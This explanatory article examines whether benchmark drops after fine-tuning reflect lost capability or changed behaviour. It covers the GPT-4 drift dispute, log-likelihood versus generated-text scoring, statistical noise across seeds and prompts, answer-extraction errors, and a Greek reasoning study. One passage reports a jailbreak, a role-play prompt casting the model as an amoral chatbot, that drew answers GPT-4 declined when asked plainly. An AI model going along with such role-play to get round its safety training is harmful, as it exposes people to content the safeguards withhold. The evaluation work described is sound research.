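# Telling lost capability from changed behaviour in fine-tuned language models

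## What does a lower score after fine-tuning measure?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material, usually to turn it into an assistant or to suit it to a field such as medicine or law. They test what the resulting model can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Scores on some benchmarks often fall after fine-tuning.

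A model may score lower after fine-tuning because it has lost knowledge or skill. It may also still have both, but now write its answers in a form that the scoring program cannot read, decline questions it used to answer, or leave out the written reasoning that used to lead it to the right result. Any of these changes can produce the same score, but they need different fixes. Lost knowledge calls for different training, whereas unreadable answers may need only a better scoring program.

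### The dispute over GPT-4

By mid-2023, many GPT-4 users believed that the model had got worse since its release that March. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, appeared to confirm this. They put the same questions to the March and June versions, both of which OpenAI had kept available. They asked each version whether 500 numbers were prime, with an instruction to think step by step. Accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of answers that an online judge accepted exactly as the model wrote them fell from 52% to 10%.

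Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that neither result showed a loss of ability. All 500 numbers in the prime-number test were prime, so a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "composite" scores zero. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always called them prime and the June version nearly always called them composite. They interpreted this as a change in the default guess, with neither version testing whether the numbers were prime. The code score fell because the June version put extra text around its programs, including the quotation marks that make a chat window display text as code, and the programs do not run with those marks in place.

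Chen and his co-authors then revised the test. They kept 500 primes and added 500 composites, drawn uniformly from those between 1,000 and 20,000. The March version scored 84.0% and the June version 51.1% (a table in the same paper has 49.6% for June). The June version classified about 99% of the numbers as composite, which is almost always wrong on a set of primes and right about half the time on a balanced set. The change in questions therefore raised its score from 2.4% to 51.1%.

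The March figure of 84% looks more like real skill, but a rule that checks only the last digit would score almost as well on the revised test. About two thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. A rule that rejected those and called everything else prime would get all the primes and two thirds of the composites right, or just under 84% overall. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every composite with a factor below 30, which is probably why the March version did so much worse on their set. This doesn't prove that the model followed a last-digit rule. Chen and colleagues read eight of the March version's worked answers, judged the logic mostly sound and found the right conclusion in seven. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at a similar answer and noticed that the model listed the possible divisors up to 139 without dividing by any of them. They concede that the line between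 running the procedure and only appearing to run it is unclear. But any doubt that the March version could test for primes is equally a reason to doubt that the June version had lost the ability.

The model's behaviour did change. The average reply to the prime question shrank from 638 characters to about 4, because the June version ignored the instruction to reason in steps and simply answered. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this too. The effect of this change is clearer in another task Chen's group ran, counting the "happy numbers" in a short interval. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.) The table shows that task alongside two others in which changing the prompt or the scoring changes the result.

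| GPT-4 on the same task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Happy numbers counted correctly, with an instruction to reason in steps | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| The same, without that instruction | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| Programs that the judge accepted as written | 52% | 10% |
| The same, after stripping out text that is not code | 52% | 70% |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21% | 5% |
| The same questions inside a "jailbreak" prompt | 78% | 31% |

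Without the instruction to reason, the June version counts happy numbers slightly better than the March version. It does much worse only when the prompt asks for steps and it does not write them. A user who wanted the right count was worse off in June, but this comparison doesn't show whether the June version could have done the arithmetic if a different prompt had got it to write out the steps.

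For code, a fall of 42 points becomes a rise of 18 when only the program is scored. The test on sensitive questions measured whether GPT-4 gave direct answers to 100 questions that such a service is not supposed to answer. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get round a model's safety training, in this case a story in which the model plays an amoral chatbot. It drew answers to 31 of the questions from the June version, so that version answered at least 26 questions under the jailbreak that it declined when asked plainly. On a survey of 1,506 opinion questions, the share that GPT-4 answered fell from 97.6% to 22.1%, and a typical June reply was that an AI has no personal opinions.

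The same artefacts can also raise a score. When GPT-4 had to look up facts through a software agent, its exact matches with the right answer rose from 1.2% to 37.8% between March and June. In the paper's example, the March version found the answer but wrote it in a form the agent could not parse.

Nobody outside OpenAI could see what had changed between the two versions, which limits what the episode can establish. Zou told Scientific American that it is very difficult to say in general whether the models are getting better or worse. When a hosted service seems to get worse, the model may not have been retrained at all. In April 2026 users had similar complaints about Claude Code, a programming tool, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes in the product around the model: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept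 deleting its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to keep replies short. When engineers tested the instructions line by line, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic's earlier *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes server faults, including one that in its worst hour sent 16% of requests for one model to machines configured for something else. A clean test of fine-tuning has to run the models from before and after it under the same known conditions.

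### What fine-tuning does to a model

A base model has had only its initial training, which is to predict text. It continues whatever it receives, and it may follow a question with another question because lists of questions are common in its training text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it further to reproduce example answers to example prompts. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked one answer as better, and trains the model to make that answer more likely relative to the other. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the pairs directly, without first training a separate model to grade answers.

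Both kinds of training normally put the text inside a chat template, a set of special tokens (words or parts of words that a model reads and writes as single units) that mark whose turn it is in the conversation. A chat model is fine-tuned on text with these markers, while a base model may never have been trained on them. Giving both models the identical prompt is therefore not necessarily fair, because one of them may have had little or no training on that format.

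An older method for evaluating base models is to put exemplars, which are worked questions and answers, in the prompt before the test question. A zero-shot prompt has no exemplars and a few-shot prompt has several. Exemplars show the model what a question looks like and what kind of answer should follow. For a base model, they may be the only indication that the answer should be a single letter.

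### Two ways of scoring an answer

Scoring by generated text means letting the model write, then having a program look for the answer in the text, perhaps a letter from A to D or a number after the word "answer", and compare it with the key. The strictest form is exact match. This method tests the kind of output a user gets, but it fails when the answer appears in an unexpected format. When Chen's group told GPT-4 to answer yes or no inside square brackets, compliance fell from 99.5% in March to 0.5% in June. The June version did use the brackets, but it capitalised the first letter.

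Log-likelihood scoring needs no writing. The evaluator takes each answer option in turn, appends it to the question and computes how probable the model finds it. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of higher mathematics, gives the usual formula. For a prompt x and an option y made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on,

L(y | x) = Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁).

An option's score is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it. The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. Logarithms of probabilities are never positive, so a plain sum tends to be lower for long options. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) instead averages over the tokens and scores only the letter of each option. When each option is a single token, one pass of the model over the question gives all the options' scores, as *Lessons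 from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) explains.

Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.20 and option B 0.10, and spreads most of the rest over ways of declining to answer. Log-likelihood scoring records A, although a user would most likely have seen a refusal. This method records an answer to every question whatever the model would have written, so refusals and odd formats cannot lower the score directly. They can still lower it indirectly, since a prompt that does not suit the model may change how the model ranks the options.

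The scoring method tends to depend on the type of model and on how much access evaluators have to it. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), log-likelihood scoring is more common for models that have had only their initial training, and exact match is standard after fine-tuning. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* scores models with public weights by log-likelihood and closed models by generated text, because the owners of closed models do not release the probabilities. A published base score and a published chat score may therefore come from different scoring methods as well as different models.

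The methods can give different results even without fine-tuning. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) measures an "inarticulate gap" in 101 languages: a model's accuracy on an implicit test of grammar minus its accuracy when it has to state its judgement in the chat. In Google's Gemma 3 models, the gap for the languages with the most training text shrinks from 22.8 points to 3.8 as the models get larger. Base models also have a positive gap, so an evaluator who finds one in a fine-tuned model needs to compare it with the base model's gap before blaming the training.

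### Capability and behaviour

Narayanan and Kapoor state their objection in terms of capability, which is what a model can do under some suitable prompt, and behaviour, which is what it does in response to a particular prompt. Elicitation is the prompt, exemplars and scoring that an evaluator uses to bring out a capability. A benchmark score is always the score of a model under a particular elicitation.

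*Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) reports an extreme case of models having a capability that their ordinary behaviour did not show. One kind of content never appeared in 300 ordinary outputs from three models (the statistical upper limit on its rate was 1.2%), although the models could reconstruct such content when asked for it in a targeted way. Counting ordinary outputs would have suggested that the models had never learned it.

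Under this definition of capability, one genuine success shows that a model has the capability, but no number of failures shows that it doesn't, since the next prompt might work. The word "suitable" also matters, because a prompt that contains the answer, or teaches the skill from nothing, would bring out a "capability" in almost any model. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability more strictly, as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items. A model that succeeds under one phrasing and fails under nine others has the capability in the first sense and arguably lacks it in the stricter one. The looser sense is the useful one for judging whether fine-tuning destroyed something, provided that the model gets the same range of prompts before and after fine-tuning.

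Narayanan and Kapoor also held that capabilities come from the initial training and that fine-tuning mostly brings them out or suppresses them. This is a reasonable starting assumption, but they had not measured it in GPT-4. Fine-tuning changes the weights (the numbers that store the model's knowledge), so it can in principle overwrite that knowledge. Their reply showed that the evidence for a loss of capability was bad, but it did not rule out a loss.

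### Splitting accuracy into three factors

A scorer that reads generated text normally counts a missing or unreadable answer as wrong. The accuracy A that it reports is then a product of three shares:

A = a × p × c

The score equals a × p × c, where a is the share of items the model attempts, p is the share of those attempts the scorer can read, and c is the accuracy among the readable answers. A refusal, including "I don't know", lowers a. A format failure, which is an attempt the scorer can't read in the requested form, lowers p. The formula is exact because the number of attempts and the number of readable answers cancel, leaving correct answers divided by items.

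The figures below are invented, to show how the split works.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After, with a and p restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted (a) | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Readable (p) | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Correct among readable (c) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Reported accuracy (A) | 77.6% | 56.9% | 76.6% |

The benchmark score falls by almost 21 points. Restoring the first two factors to their old values reduces the fall to about one point, but this does not necessarily mean that the model has lost very little capability.

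The GPT-4 results only partly fit the scheme. The unanswered sensitive questions lower a, and the quotation marks around the code lower p. But when the June version gave a count of happy numbers without reasoning first, it made a readable attempt and got the answer wrong. Skipping the reasoning is a change in behaviour, yet it lowers c, so a fall in c does not prove that capability was lost.

### Why the split is not yet proof

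A steady c does not prove that the capability is intact either, because the two values of c in the example come from different sets of questions. The scorer could read answers to 97% of the items before fine-tuning but only 72% afterwards. If the items that dropped out are harder than the rest, 0.79 is an accuracy on an easier test. Suppose the original model had scored 88% on the items that the fine-tuned model answered readably and about 51% on the others. Its total would still be 77.6%, but the fine-tuned model would be nine points worse on the items they share, and the table would not show this. An evaluator who has kept the answers item by item can easily check for such a drop by comparing the two models on the same questions, though the fine-tuned model's performance on the missing items would still be unknown.

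The bias can also run the other way. A model that declines questions because of their subject may be declining easy ones.

The share of the fall attributed to each factor also depends on the order in which the factors are restored. In the example, restoring a before p attributes 5.7 points to the attempts and 14.1 to the readable format, while restoring p before a attributes 7.0 and 12.8. Both calculations are correct. The factors multiply, so the number of points an extra attempt adds depends on how likely the scorer is to be able to read it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and removes the dependence on order, giving 31% of the fall to a, 65% to p and 4% to c. These are shares of a ratio, so they do not convert uniquely into percentage points. An evaluator who reports points should name the order or give the range.

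The true accuracy can be bounded without assuming anything about the missing answers. After fine-tuning, 28% of the items in the example have no readable answer, so the true accuracy lies between the reported 56.9%, if all of those answers were wrong, and 84.9%, if all were right. The original score of 77.6% falls within this range, so the data are compatible with a large loss, no loss or even an improvement. To match the original score, the fine-tuned model would have to be right on about 74% of the missing items. The original model's true accuracy is also uncertain, but only between 77.6% and 80.6%, because just 3% of its answers are missing.

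Only the missing answers can narrow this range. Of the 28%, 18 points are attempts that the scorer could not read, but a person can check their text. If 79% of those attempts turned out to be correct, the bounds would narrow to 71.1% and 81.1%. The remaining ten points are questions that the model declined, so the evaluator has to ask them again with a prompt that gets a reply. The new prompt may also change how well the model answers, so the evaluator has to test the original model with it too.

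## Is the drop larger than the noise?

All of these calculations treat the two scores as exact. The scores would differ somewhat with other questions of the same kind, another random training seed, or another wording of the prompt. If a drop is no larger than this variation, there may be nothing to explain.

### The choice of questions

Suppose a model answers 780 of 1,000 questions correctly before fine-tuning and 750 afterwards. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference (roughly, how far chance alone tends to move it) would be about 1.9 points, and a 3-point drop could easily be due to chance. But both models answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. A paired comparison removes this shared difficulty by comparing the two models' results on each question.

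| | Right after fine-tuning | Wrong after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 720 | 60 |
| Wrong before | 30 | 190 |

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the 90 questions whose result changed. If fine-tuning had left accuracy alone, each of them would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. With b questions newly wrong and c newly right,

z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 30 / √90 = 3.2

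so the fall is 3.2 standard errors. Chance would produce a split this lopsided towards losses about once in a thousand times.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of this test to models compressed to reduce running costs, which pose the same statistical problem as fine-tuned ones. Running part of Llama 3.1 8B's computation at 8-bit precision lowered its accuracy over 25,282 questions by only 0.79 points, but according to the test, the probability of a fall that large by chance was about 1 in 60,000. Another 8-bit version changed almost as many results (8.7% of questions, against 9.0%), yet its accuracy rose very slightly. The evidence of a loss is therefore how far changes from right to wrong outnumber changes from wrong to right, rather than the total number of changes.

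Some results change even when nobody has altered the model. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same command twice, 1.3% of the results flipped, and changing the hardware or software flipped up to 2.8%, because tiny rounding errors can lead a model to generate a different sentence. A question that a model newly gets wrong is therefore not necessarily a fact it has forgotten, and surveys of forgetting have to correct their counts for chance.

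Small benchmarks are much noisier. On a test of 198 questions, 12 newly wrong answers and 6 newly right ones again make a fall of 3 points, but z is only 1.4. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, has a widely used version of this size. *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that one untuned model scored 48.0%, 56.6% and 53.5% in three evaluations on it. On the far larger MMLU-Pro, the same model's three scores were within a tenth of a point of each other. An evaluator who ran GPQA once before fine-tuning and once after could therefore see a change of 8 points even if the training had no effect.

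Averaging several answers to each question reduces this kind of noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates how much this helps on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half the problems, a difference must reach 11 points to be significant at the 5% level if the scores are treated as independent. Pairing the scores by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging can't remove the uncertainty that comes from which questions were chosen for the test.

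McNemar's test also assumes that the questions are independent. Counting ten rewordings of one question as ten separate questions makes the result look more certain than it is. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with this by resampling whole questions, each with all its rewordings.

### Variation between training runs

A z of 3.2 is good evidence that this fine-tuned model is worse than this original on questions of this kind, but it doesn't measure variation between training runs. That variation may not matter to a company deciding whether to release the model it has. It does matter for the claim that this training lowers scores by 3 points, because that claim covers every model the same training could have produced, and a single run provides only one of them.

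Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*) had spent weeks comparing training sets before they found out how much this can matter. They were teaching models to reason in Greek with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. They then trained one configuration of a Qwen model three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the added matrices and the order of the training examples. The benchmark stayed the same, and the models always chose the most probable next token, so sampling added no randomness to the answers.

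The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Their starting point, the released model, scored 77.2%, so fine-tuning appeared to lower the score by 1.0, 8.5 or 0.8 points, depending on the seed. The researchers had been interpreting differences between training sets that were all smaller than the 7.7-point range across these runs, and they withdrew five conclusions.

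The bad run lost most ground in logic, where it scored about 20 points below the other runs, and it also missed the requested answer format far more often. The logic questions ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Changing the seed reduced the share of true statements that a model recognised as true from 84.7% to 17.3%, while its results on false and unknown statements stayed about the same. Kirouane and Petrocheilos interpret this as a shift in the model's default from "true" to "unknown", similar to GPT-4's changed default on prime numbers. So a change of seed can alter behaviour in a way that looks like a large loss of reasoning ability.

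They give the standard formula for the number of runs needed on each side of a comparison:

n ≳ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the difference we want to detect. The constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. With σ = 4.4, detecting their largest single-run effect, 6.3 points, takes about 11 runs per side, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points takes about 40, both more than they could run.

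The formula includes a factor of 2 because the original comparison was between two training methods, each with its own variation. When a fine-tuned model is compared with the fixed model it came from, only one side varies, so the factor drops out. About 6 runs would then be enough to detect a 6.3-point fall, but a 3-point fall would need 23.

These numbers depend on the estimate of σ, which is very rough because it comes from only three runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos report a 95% interval for σ of 2.3 to 27.7 points. For the 6.3-point effect, the formula gives 3 runs per side at the low end of that interval and about 400 at the high end. The interval also assumes that scores follow a bell curve. But two runs scored near 76 and one near 69, which, as they remark, looks more like a procedure that usually works and sometimes fails, and three runs can't show how often it fails.

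*AQLoRA* (2026) shows that three runs can be too few to compare the variance of two methods. After three runs of each, one method had 71 times the variance of the other, which was significant by the usual test. The ratio fell to 1.9 after four runs of each and 1.2 after six. Results also varied about as much with the same seed as with different seeds, because the computation was not fully reproducible, so fixing the seed doesn't make a single run trustworthy.

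Other studies have found much smaller spreads than the Greek one. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, fine-tuned already instruction-tuned Qwen models and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, the standard deviation over three seeds was about 0.6 points for both SFT and DPO. For DPO at 3 billion parameters, it was 2.0 points over two seeds. Li's first experiments had shown no variation at all because the training software was ignoring the seed. *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) reports standard deviations between 0.1 and 0.5 points on GSM8K and on the general-knowledge test MMLU. It would be wrong to take a figure from one study, whether 4.4 points or 0.2, and apply it to a different model, method and test.

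Average accuracy can also stay steady while answers to individual questions change. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller language model, five times on each of several tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy averaged 85% with a standard deviation under half a percentage point, yet two runs disagreed on about 5% of the questions on average.

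A small p-value calculated over test questions doesn't measure how reliably a difference would recur with new training seeds. *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* (2026) compares ordinary LoRA with a variant on GSM8K, using three seeds. The variant scored 3.4, 7.2 and 3.0 points higher. McNemar's test on the pooled questions from all three runs gives a p-value of about one in ten million. But there are only three pairs of runs, and a t-test on the three differences gives p = 0.08. The variant may well be better, since it scored higher with every seed.

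Kirouane and Petrocheilos did find one effect on accuracy that they were willing to keep, based on many runs. Six models trained only on reasoning examples averaged 73.6%, and nine that then had a second phase including ordinary conversational examples averaged 66.7%. Randomly shuffling the labels of the 15 models would produce a gap that large about 8 times in 10,000. However, the training sets differed within both groups. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos shuffled labels only among models with the same version of the training set, just 16 arrangements were possible and p rose to 0.125. The second phase probably reduces accuracy, but a balanced experiment would be needed to confirm it.

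Measures of behaviour can vary less between seeds than accuracy does, but not always. Across the three Greek seeds, the median length of the written reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. However, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that a small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed.

### The wording of the prompt

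An evaluator can average over several prompts as well as several seeds, but shouldn't average over every difference between prompts. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) distinguishes replicates from protocols. Replicates are interchangeable versions of a prompt that the reported result doesn't name, such as different wordings of the instructions or orders of the answer options. Variation between replicates is noise, so the evaluator averages over it. A protocol is a condition that the result does name, as in "zero-shot accuracy" or "two-shot accuracy". Each protocol measures something different, so the evaluator reports its result separately. Li and Ni fix the classification before looking at the data, and when in doubt they treat a condition as a protocol.

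Researchers tested 15 instruction-tuned models on ARC-Easy, a set of 2,365 multiple-choice science questions. They combined four prompt wordings with four option orders, so each model answered every question under 16 prompts without examples and the same 16 with two examples. They scored the option letters by log-likelihood.

| Qwen2-1.5B's accuracy minus Llama-3.2-3B's | Difference |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | −3.8 points |
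| Two-shot | +16.6 points |
| Average of the two | +6.4 points |

The average makes Qwen look better overall and hides the reversal. Li and Ni compared 270 pairs of models across four benchmarks and found 16 such reversals. In 15 of them, averaging the scores from the two protocols put one model ahead.

Fifteen of the 16 reversals involve Llama-3.2-3B, so they are mostly evidence about one model's trouble with exemplars. Its accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 88.5% to 67.7% when the prompt included two exemplars, but the drop disappeared when the same exemplars appeared as earlier turns of a chat. The exemplars lowered its accuracy by 10 points under one set of instructions and by 51 under another. An evaluator who tried only one wording could not have known how typical the result was.

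With this many comparisons, some differences will look significant by chance. Fifteen models make 105 pairs, and two protocols make 210 differences. An ordinary 95% interval misses the true value one time in twenty, so we would expect about ten of the 210 to miss. Li and Ni use simultaneous intervals, which are wide enough to give about a 95% chance that all 210 contain their true values. They set the width by simulating all the errors at once, keeping the correlations between them, and seeing how large the largest error usually gets. On ARC-Easy, each interval extends 3.5 standard errors either side of the estimate, compared with about 2 for an ordinary interval. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with a single fine-tuned model. Twelve independent comparisons, such as six benchmarks under two protocols, would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm if each had a 5% risk.

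Li and Ni name an overall winner only if the intervals for both protocols exclude zero in the same direction. On ARC-Easy, this rule gave 93 winners, five reversals and seven undecided pairs, which they do not call ties. In simulations where one model was better under both protocols, the method identified it in 89.5% of cases, whereas averaging found a winner in nearly all. But when the simulated rankings reversed, averaging declared a false overall winner 64.6% of the time.

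The guarantee covers only the prompts tested. When Li and Ni wrote four new wordings for ARC-Easy, one of the 93 winners changed. The guarantee also requires both models to get the same prompts. As a check, they compared each model with itself, scoring it once on half of the prompts and once on the other half. Even their stricter method found a "better" model in 3.6% of these comparisons, and averaging the protocols did so in 18.7%.

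Their experiments compare different models, but the procedure works equally well for a model before and after fine-tuning. Suppose the fine-tuned model is 10 points worse zero-shot but no worse with exemplars. Averaging the two results would give a loss of 5 points, which is wrong for both protocols and hides the best clue to what changed, which is that the loss appears only without exemplars.

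## How much of the drop is answers the scorer cannot read?

A drop too large to be noise may still come from the scoring program. The program has to find an answer in the model's output before marking it, and fine-tuning can change how a model presents its answers as well as how often they are right.

### How a program finds the answer

Suppose the prompt asks the model to end with "The answer is" and a letter on a new line. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the scorer uses the markers around the reasoning to separate it from the reply. It then searches the reply with a regular expression, a pattern that describes the text to find, in this case "answer is" followed by a letter. It cleans up the match, for example by removing brackets and spaces, and compares it with the answer key.

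Each of these steps can fail. *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) describes a failure to separate the reasoning from the reply. Researchers wanted to know whether extra training had stopped a Llama model from repeating a memorised text in its reasoning, and their program found almost none of the text. But in at least 60% of the tests the model had left out the marker that closes its reasoning, and the memorised text fell outside the part the program searched. When the researchers wrote the beginning of the response for the model, the memorised text appeared in at least 98% of cases.

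When searching a response for the answer, a strict scorer accepts only the requested form, while a lenient one also tries others. The very lenient scorer in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) tries five patterns in order, then has a small language model read the response and name the letter. The choice of scorer matters more for some models than for others. According to *ABCD* (2026), the requested pattern was enough to read over 95% of most models' answers to MMLU-Pro, but only about 70–80% of the answers from two DeepSeek models.

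Lenient scoring also introduces errors. The first scorer in Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek study searched the whole response and took the last option mentioned. If a model gave its answer and then explained why the other options were wrong, the scorer took an option from the explanation instead. On one test, this error gave a fine-tuned model a false advantage of 29.8 points, until the researchers made the scorer look for the requested line first.

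Their scoring program also misread Greek numbers. Greek writes 17.500 for seventeen thousand five hundred and 3,5 for three and a half, but the program deleted commas and treated full stops as decimal points. It therefore rejected five right answers from one model, which lowered that model's mathematics score by 0.45 points. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) found the same assumption about number format in a public scoring script for a multilingual maths benchmark, where it can penalise answers in French and German.

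The program may find and read an answer correctly but still fail to match it to the key. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives the example of a checker that rejected 0.028672 when the key was 448/15625, which is exactly the same number.

### How large the errors are

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 instruction-tuned models on 15 benchmarks, asking each model to finish with "Final answer:" and its answer. It compared a regular-expression scorer's verdicts with those of a large language model that saw the question, the response and the correct answer. The language model's verdicts matched human ones on 97.5% of a sample of 3,212. The table divides the regular-expression scorer's errors, in percentage points of accuracy, into answers it could not find and answers it found but compared wrongly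 with the correct answer.

| Model and type of task | Total error | Answer not found | Answer compared wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B, open-form maths | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 |
| Gemma-3 27B, answers taken from a passage | −28.7 | 0.0 | −28.7 |
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B, multiple choice | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

The Gemma and Qwen models nearly always wrote the requested line, but a low rate of missing lines does not show that the scorer is marking answers correctly. Larger models usually made fewer format errors, though there were exceptions. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama-3 70B left out the line 92% of the time, compared with 18% for the 8B version. The scorer lowered the larger model's measured accuracy by 73 points and the smaller model's by 20.

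Programs that check mathematical answers mostly err by being too strict. In the studies that *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews, at least 99% of the maths answers that such programs accepted were right, but on average they accepted only 86–93% of the right answers. On general science questions, they accepted just 35–58% of the right answers. Acceptance also depends heavily on settings, with four configurations accepting between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, all equivalent to the answer key. According to *TinyV* (2025), programs most often reject right answers because of differences in language, formatting and notation.

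If a scorer wrongly rejects the same share of answers before and after fine-tuning, both scores are too low, but most of the error cancels when they are compared. The comparison becomes less reliable when training changes how a model writes its answers, for instance by switching its language or replacing fractions with decimals.

A language-model judge does not necessarily solve this. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* compares a rule-based checker with a language-model judge on 500 answers to MATH problems. The checker rejected 52 right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while the judge rejected 81 right answers and accepted 168 wrong ones. Evaluators who use a judge need to check a sample of its verdicts by hand, as Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues did.

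### What happens when the model has less to write

An evaluator can avoid extracting answers by using log-likelihood scoring, or simplify extraction by telling the model to write only the final line. Both methods also change the task. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compared them with freer formats and averaged the accuracies over their models.

| Benchmark | Log-likelihood | Final line only | Reasoning allowed, then final line | Any format |
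|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 21.1% | 38.0% | 44.3% | 42.6% |
| MMLU | 39.9% | 59.4% | 62.0% | 60.5% |
| GSM8K | – | 43.1% | 73.6% | 73.6% |
| HotpotQA (questions on a passage) | – | 66.0% | 71.0% | 82.4% |

The models are the same in every column, so none of these differences reflects a change in capability. Allowing only the final line lowers GSM8K scores by 30 points because the models can't write out their working. Using one format before fine-tuning and another afterwards could easily produce a drop of that size.

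*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a less visible weakness of log-likelihood scoring. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. It then asked how many of 100 readers would get the question right and permitted only the replies 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In 118 of 120 cases, Qwen3-4B's most likely next token was a letter. The median combined probability of the five permitted numbers was around 10⁻¹⁵, but the scorer still rescaled their probabilities to add up to one and reported a forecast. Averaged over three Qwen models, the forecasts were no better than chance at predicting whether a reader would answer correctly. They became somewhat better than chance when the researchers started the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about".

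Guo and colleagues suggest adding up the probabilities of the permitted options before rescaling, and treating a total below one half as a warning. It is only a warning, because some scores they tested still ranked answers well when the total was tiny. But if the total is high before fine-tuning and close to zero afterwards, the log-likelihood scores from before and after may not measure the same thing.

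### The Greek reasoning study

Kirouane and Petrocheilos provide the most detailed case of a drop after fine-tuning that might be due to format. They started from four models: Qwen3.6-35B, OpenAI's Gpt-OSS-20B and two generations of NVIDIA's Nemotron. They call these "base" models, but all four are finished releases that can already reason before answering. When given questions in Greek, the models reasoned in English or in a mixture of scripts.

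The researchers used LoRA to train the models on about 118,000 Greek examples. Half contained written reasoning, nearly all of it generated by commercial models, and the other half were ordinary instructions and conversations. For the released versions, the researchers also paired Greek problems with their English originals so that the model would reason in the language of the question. The benchmark has 5,156 Greek questions: 1,345 in mathematics, 3,267 in commonsense and 544 in logic. The logic score averages the shares of true, false and unknown statements that the model classifies correctly, so guessing gives about 33%.

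Every prompt asks for a specific final line. The scorer looks for that line first and searches the rest of the text only if the line is missing, so the reported accuracies are already fairly lenient. The researchers report that the fine-tuned Gpt-OSS left out the line 70% of the time. To fix this, they added examples of properly finished answers, which made up 2% of the training mix. The repaired model left out the line 26% of the time.

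| Gpt-OSS on Greek questions | Maths | Commonsense | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, starting model | 90.7% | 63.2% | 32.2% |
| Accuracy, fine-tuned, before repair | 74.6% | 53.7% | 25.2% |
| Accuracy, fine-tuned, after repair | 78.6% | 53.3% | 26.5% |
| Line missing, starting model | 2.4% | 5.2% | 0.7% |
| Line missing, before repair | 34.9% | 83.5% | 77.4% |
| Line missing, after repair | 17.2% | 25.7% | 50.9% |
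| Accuracy where the line is present, before repair | 92.2% | 60.2% | 36.5% |
| Accuracy where the line is present, after repair | 94.4% | 58.2% | 30.0% |

Before the repair, the fine-tuned model scored 74.6% on maths, 16 points below the starting model. Among answers that included the requested line, its accuracy was 92.2%, slightly above the starting model's overall score. Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that a substantial share of each loss comes from format.

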